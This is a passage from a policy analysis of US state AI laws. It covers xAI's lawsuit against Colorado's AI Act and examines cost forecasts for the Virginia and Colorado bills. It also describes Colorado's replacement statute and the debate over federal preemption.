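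These criticisms do not prove that the laws were clear. An undefined exemption worries a cautious company, and a careless one can exploit it.

### The xAI lawsuit

xAI filed its suit against Weiser on 9 April 2026. It argued that the act would force it to change Grok's output to match the state's views, in violation of the First Amendment. It also claimed that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders and burdening interstate commerce. If a Colorado resident visited an out-of-state clinic that used Grok in a medical decision, for example, xAI feared it could be liable in Colorado. Its other claims were that the act was unconstitutionally vague and that it violated the Equal Protection Clause.

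A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if it has so few standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement. xAI asked how detailed a "high-level" summary of training data must be, and how far back "historical discrimination" goes. The act did not settle either question. xAI also asked whether a single consumer's report would oblige a developer to notify the attorney general. The act was clearer on this point than xAI suggested, because the duty arose only from the developer's own testing or from a credible report by a deployer.

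The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Relying on the Equal Protection Clause, the department objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impacts while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". It predicted that deployers would feel pressure to adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, 2026).

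The act required reasonable care against unlawful impacts, not equal numbers, though an employer looking at a list of 20 men and 10 women might well feel pressure to balance it. Since 1991, federal law has also barred employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. The employer's safer remedy would be to drop any criterion that disadvantages women and has no bearing on the job.

The diversity exemption was also narrower than the department's description suggests. It covered AI that a business used solely for "expanding" a pool of applicants, customers or participants. That would let the employer advertise more widely, but would not clearly let it favor anyone already in the pool.

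The court has not ruled on any of these arguments. It let the department join the case on the day the department asked, and on 27 April a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause the case. The order bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. It also covers the law that legislators passed in May to replace the act. xAI does not have to request the injunction until 28 days after the state adopts final rules, and no request had appeared on the docket by mid-November 2026.

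## What compliance would cost and whether a patchwork has formed

Thierer told CIO Dive in March 2025 that the wave of state AI bills threatened to create a "confusing patchwork" with enormous compliance costs, especially for smaller technology companies. Neither HB 2094 nor the Colorado AI Act took effect, so nobody could measure the cost of complying with either, and the figures that opponents cite are forecasts. Whether a patchwork has formed is easier to check, because legislatures keep records of what they pass.

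### Forecasts for Virginia

The best-known estimate of HB 2094's cost in Virginia comes from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, wrote in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025) that compliance could cost the state's "AI stakeholders" $290 million, with further costs at each model update. CIO Dive reported the same number. But The National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) put the cost to AI developers at nearly $30 million, attributing the figure only to "industry analysts".

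The $30 million and $290 million figures may not conflict. HB 2094 placed duties on deployers as well as developers, so $30 million could be the developers' share of a larger total. The lower figure could also be a mistake or another group's estimate. $290 million is the better-supported figure for the Chamber of Progress study, since the head of the group gave it in a signed article.

Kovacevich did not explain how the group reached its $290 million estimate. The article doesn't give the number of affected businesses or the price of an impact assessment, and it leaves unclear how much of the cost would recur every year. It values Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion. If AI companies alone had to pay the $290 million, the cost would equal 17% of that value, but the burden would be much lighter if every bank, hospital and employer using a covered system shared it.

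The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), which also opposed the bill, warned that it could cost small businesses $10,000 to $500,000 a year and large corporations more than $10 million. The small-business range is too wide to help a company set a budget. Enforcement looked cheap by comparison, since the Virginia attorney general's office expected to need three more staff, at $425,475 a year.

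### Where Colorado's $5.5 billion came from

The most widely repeated estimates for Colorado are a loss of $5.5 billion in GDP and about 30,000 jobs in 2030. They come from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group that favors free enterprise. Its analysts tested several assumptions in REMI, a commercial model of the regional economy, and the results varied widely.

| Assumed effect of the act | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
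|---|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| The technology sector's contribution to GDP growth falls by 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Spending on human-resources technology rises by 10% | 1,480 | $171 million |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | About 40,000 | More than $4 billion |

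The first two percentages come from a 2018 study by Jia, Jin and Wagman of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. According to the institute, the study found that European venture capital deals fell by at least 17% after the law took effect, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. The institute expected Colorado's venture capital investment to grow by about $292 million in 2026. A 17% cut would remove about $50 million of that, and the model converted the missing investment into lost jobs and output.

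The institute called the 39.6% case "more likely" than the 17% one. It then rounded the percentage to 40 and applied it to the whole technology sector's contribution to Colorado's growth, which multiplied the estimated job losses by about forty. The institute defended this step by calling lost venture capital the tip of the iceberg, but it offered no evidence that the rest of the sector would shrink at the same rate. Established technology companies fund much of their growth from sales and borrowing, so a fall in the size of startup deals is weak evidence of how they would fare.

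The GDPR is also a poor stand-in for Colorado's act. It applies to almost any organization that handles Europeans' personal data, whereas most of the Colorado duties applied only to AI used in important decisions. A software company that kept its Colorado customers could not have escaped the act by moving to Texas, because the act covered developers doing business in Colorado wherever they were based.

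The institute presented 30,359 lost jobs as the maximum. For scale, Colorado added 22,100 jobs in 2024. Kyle Shannon, a Denver technology entrepreneur, repeated the $5.5 billion and 30,000-job figures as "one estimate" in an opinion piece for The Colorado Sun, without naming the institute or mentioning its much smaller results.

The last row of the table assumes a 1% rise in production costs, which the institute called "highly conservative", though it admitted choosing the figure partly because it had little data. Its own report gives reason to doubt that description. It cites the research firm Gartner's finding that companies spend about 1.5% of their operating expenses, or 0.8% of revenue, on human resources. A 1% rise would therefore mean that complying with the act cost a hospital or a bank close to what a typical company spends on its entire human-resources function.

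The human-resources estimate is more modest and at least starts from what companies actually spend. The institute assumed the act would raise spending on human-resources technology by 5% to 10%, or $49.7 million to $99.4 million statewide. It justified the 10% figure by citing research that found AI language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of most workers. That research estimated how much work AI might change, so it doesn't show what an impact assessment would cost.

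### From Colorado to the whole country

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, extended these forecasts nationwide. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) reported that rules like Colorado's could slow small businesses' AI investment by 0.17% and eliminate 92,000 jobs, but did not explain where the 0.17% came from. Colorado has a little under 2% of the American population, so its proportional share of those job losses would be roughly 1,600. Yet the same article cites a loss of 40,000 jobs in Colorado alone.

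Their larger forecast was a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030, based on a 1% fall in productivity. The Common Sense Institute took the 1% figure from The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, which had used it to calculate that similar rules would cost that state's economy $38 billion. The Common Sense Institute called the figure an assumption, but Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the institute "projects" the fall.

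The Common Sense Institute explained that the 1% stood for productivity growth that AI would otherwise have brought, and noted that forecasters such as the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs expected AI to add between 0.1% and 1.5%. A full 1% loss would therefore mean that rules on one category of AI use eliminated most or all of the forecast gain, and nothing in the chain of estimates supports an effect that large.

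Crenshaw and Richards also cited survey results in which 65 percent of small businesses worried about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, and a third said they would scale back their use of AI under rules like those in Colorado and California. These answers are evidence of real anxiety, but the owners were predicting how they would react to rules that most of them had never had to follow. The article's figure of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California includes the cost of new privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as AI rules.

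A better argument about cost does not depend on any of these models. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that the main long-run cost of regulation is the products that never appear because of it. A law can have this effect before anyone enforces it. Shannon cited a 2026 report from the Colorado Chamber Foundation as evidence that companies had rethought plans to invest in the state after the act passed. If so, the act imposed some costs without ever applying, but companies that want a law repealed have a reason to blame it for their decisions.

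The forecasts also leave out benefits, which are just as hard to see. The Common Sense Institute acknowledged that its report generally did not address effects on consumers. Neither Kovacevich nor the U.S. Chamber weighed the costs against any gain from preventing discrimination. In the hospital program that Obermeyer's team studied, that gain would have included better health for Black patients whom the program passed over for extra care. A forecast that omits such benefits cannot show that a law's costs outweigh them, even if it shows that the law is expensive.

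### What the three states did

Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed HB 2094, arguing that it would harm job creation and investment and that existing laws already protected consumers, CIO Dive reported. He also thought its framework was too rigid for a fast-moving industry and especially hard on startups without legal departments. His executive order on AI stayed in force. According to The National Law Review, the order requires companies that supply AI to Virginia's state agencies to meet standards on transparency, risk and data protection.

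The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a less alarming picture of the bill, HB 2094, in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next for State-Level AI*. Like the European Union's AI Act, the bill set duties according to risk, but it did not ban any uses of AI. CSIS pointed out that industry had consistently asked for risk-based regulation.

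In Texas, legislators dropped the duty to look for discrimination before TRAIGA passed. Colorado legislators took longer. A bill to amend the Colorado AI Act failed in spring 2025, and they then moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of SB 26-189, shows that senators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May 2026 and Polis signed it into law on 14 May. The 2024 act therefore never took effect, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) confirms.

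Robert Rodriguez was a sponsor of both the old law and the new one, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, so the rewrite was more than a victory for the act's opponents. It also does not show that the forecasts were right. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes months of legal and political pressure before the bill passed, and legislators can yield to pressure whether or not the numbers behind it are sound.

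SB 26-189 applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the law's duties begin when an automated tool "materially influences" such a decision. Businesses must then meet transparency and documentation requirements, and consumers gain certain rights. The biggest change is that the new law has no affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, an omission noted in DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

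The employer with the ranking program must therefore tell applicants about the tool but doesn't have to check whether it ranks women lower. Discrimination remains illegal under other laws. Holland & Knight reports that SB 26-189 cancels any contract clause that would make one company cover another's liability for that other company's discriminatory use of these tools. A software vendor could not, for instance, make its customers pay for the vendor's own discrimination.

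Enforcement is also more lenient than under the 2024 act, which did not guarantee businesses time to correct a violation. According to a summary by the Colorado General Assembly, the attorney general must give a business written notice and 60 days to fix an alleged violation before taking action. This requirement expires on 1 January 2030. Lenders and schools that already give consumers notices under federal law count as meeting the disclosure requirements.

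The Common Sense Institute's forecasts do not apply to this law because they were based on yearly impact assessments and a duty to prevent discrimination, which were among the most demanding parts of the old act.

### Bills, laws and the patchwork

Critics who warn of a patchwork usually begin with the number of bills. According to CIO Dive, legislators in 45 states introduced 635 AI bills in 2024, and by late March 2025 they were considering about 921 more, though the accounting firm KPMG counted closer to 800. Crenshaw and Richards counted more than 1,100 for 2025. These counts reflect legislative interest, but companies have to comply only with bills that become law, as nearly 100 of the 2024 bills did, or about one in six.

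Most of the enacted laws had little to do with decisions about jobs or loans. Levine sorted them into studies of AI, liability for AI-generated content, and regulation of AI models. By May 2024, 28 states had passed laws to study AI. Eighteen had made it a crime to create pornographic deepfakes of people without their consent, and 14 had rules on deepfakes in elections. Few of these laws would affect a company that sells tenant-scoring software.

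Levine's third group was small and began with Colorado and Utah, whose laws have little in common. Utah's law, which created the sandbox that Thierer favors, mainly clarifies how existing rules apply to AI. Counting both laws as evidence of a single regulatory trend exaggerates the trend's size.

The Common Sense Institute reached a similar count despite opposing Colorado's act. In August 2025 it reported that more than 40 states had some AI legislation, mostly on subjects such as deepfakes and music copyright, but only four had a broader framework: Colorado, California, Utah and Texas. In 46% of states, nobody had introduced a framework bill.

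The list had grown only a little by the spring of 2026. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* showed eight signed laws in five states, with New York as the fifth. Colorado's was the only one in the tracker's category for automated decisions. Similar bills were still pending in California and Hawaii.

Chatbot laws have spread much faster. Holland & Knight (2026) listed laws on AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate a personal relationship, in eight states by June 2026. Dickinson Wright's *Take Two (AI) Bills And Call Me In the Morning* counted six before Connecticut's because it left out Georgia and Nebraska. Either way, a company that offers a companion chatbot nationwide has several sets of rules to follow. Most of those rules address issues such as suicide risk and the protection of children, and they don't add to the work of an employer that ranks job applicants.

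A patchwork of laws on AI decisions has begun to form in hiring. Connecticut's legislature passed SB 5 on 1 May 2026. S&P Global reported that Connecticut had joined California and Colorado among the few states that directly regulate AI in employment decisions. All three require employers to give notice before they use such tools. Beyond notice, Connecticut emphasizes the right to see and correct personal data, while the other two emphasize opting out or appealing. Connecticut employers must also disclose whether layoffs they report under federal law are related to AI.

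That list leaves out Illinois and New York City. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. A national employer therefore has at least five sets of rules to read, with real differences between them. That is a nuisance, especially for a small company, but it is far from fifty conflicting laws. The employer could also avoid some of the work by sending the same advance notice everywhere.

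Crenshaw and Richards also argue that a company operating nationwide is effectively bound by the strictest state's rules. Levine calls a version of this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital, because companies tend to design their products for the biggest markets. Businesses would then have something close to a single national standard, so this objection is more about democracy than confusion, since Californians would have chosen the standard for everyone else. California is large enough for this to be a serious concern, but Colorado probably isn't, and its 2024 act never had the chance to set a standard for anyone.

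### Congress and preemption

According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. The U.S. Chamber and the National Small Business Association supported it. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it. A five-year compromise failed to win enough support in the Senate. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee backed the moratorium at first but turned against it. She wanted federal protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, in place before Congress blocked the states.

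On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium provision. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted with the majority after the compromise collapsed. Still, the vote showed that preemption without federal rules to replace state ones had too little support to pass.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in it he criticized Colorado's act by name. The administration still needed a judge or Congress to displace a state law. The department joined xAI's suit against Colorado four months after the order. The White House also considered a deal in Congress that would trade online safety bills for partial preemption. Withrow and Thierer opposed that deal in June 2026.

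By the November 2026 elections, Congress had not passed a law broadly preempting state AI rules. Colorado's new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, but the order in xAI's case still prevents the attorney general from enforcing it.
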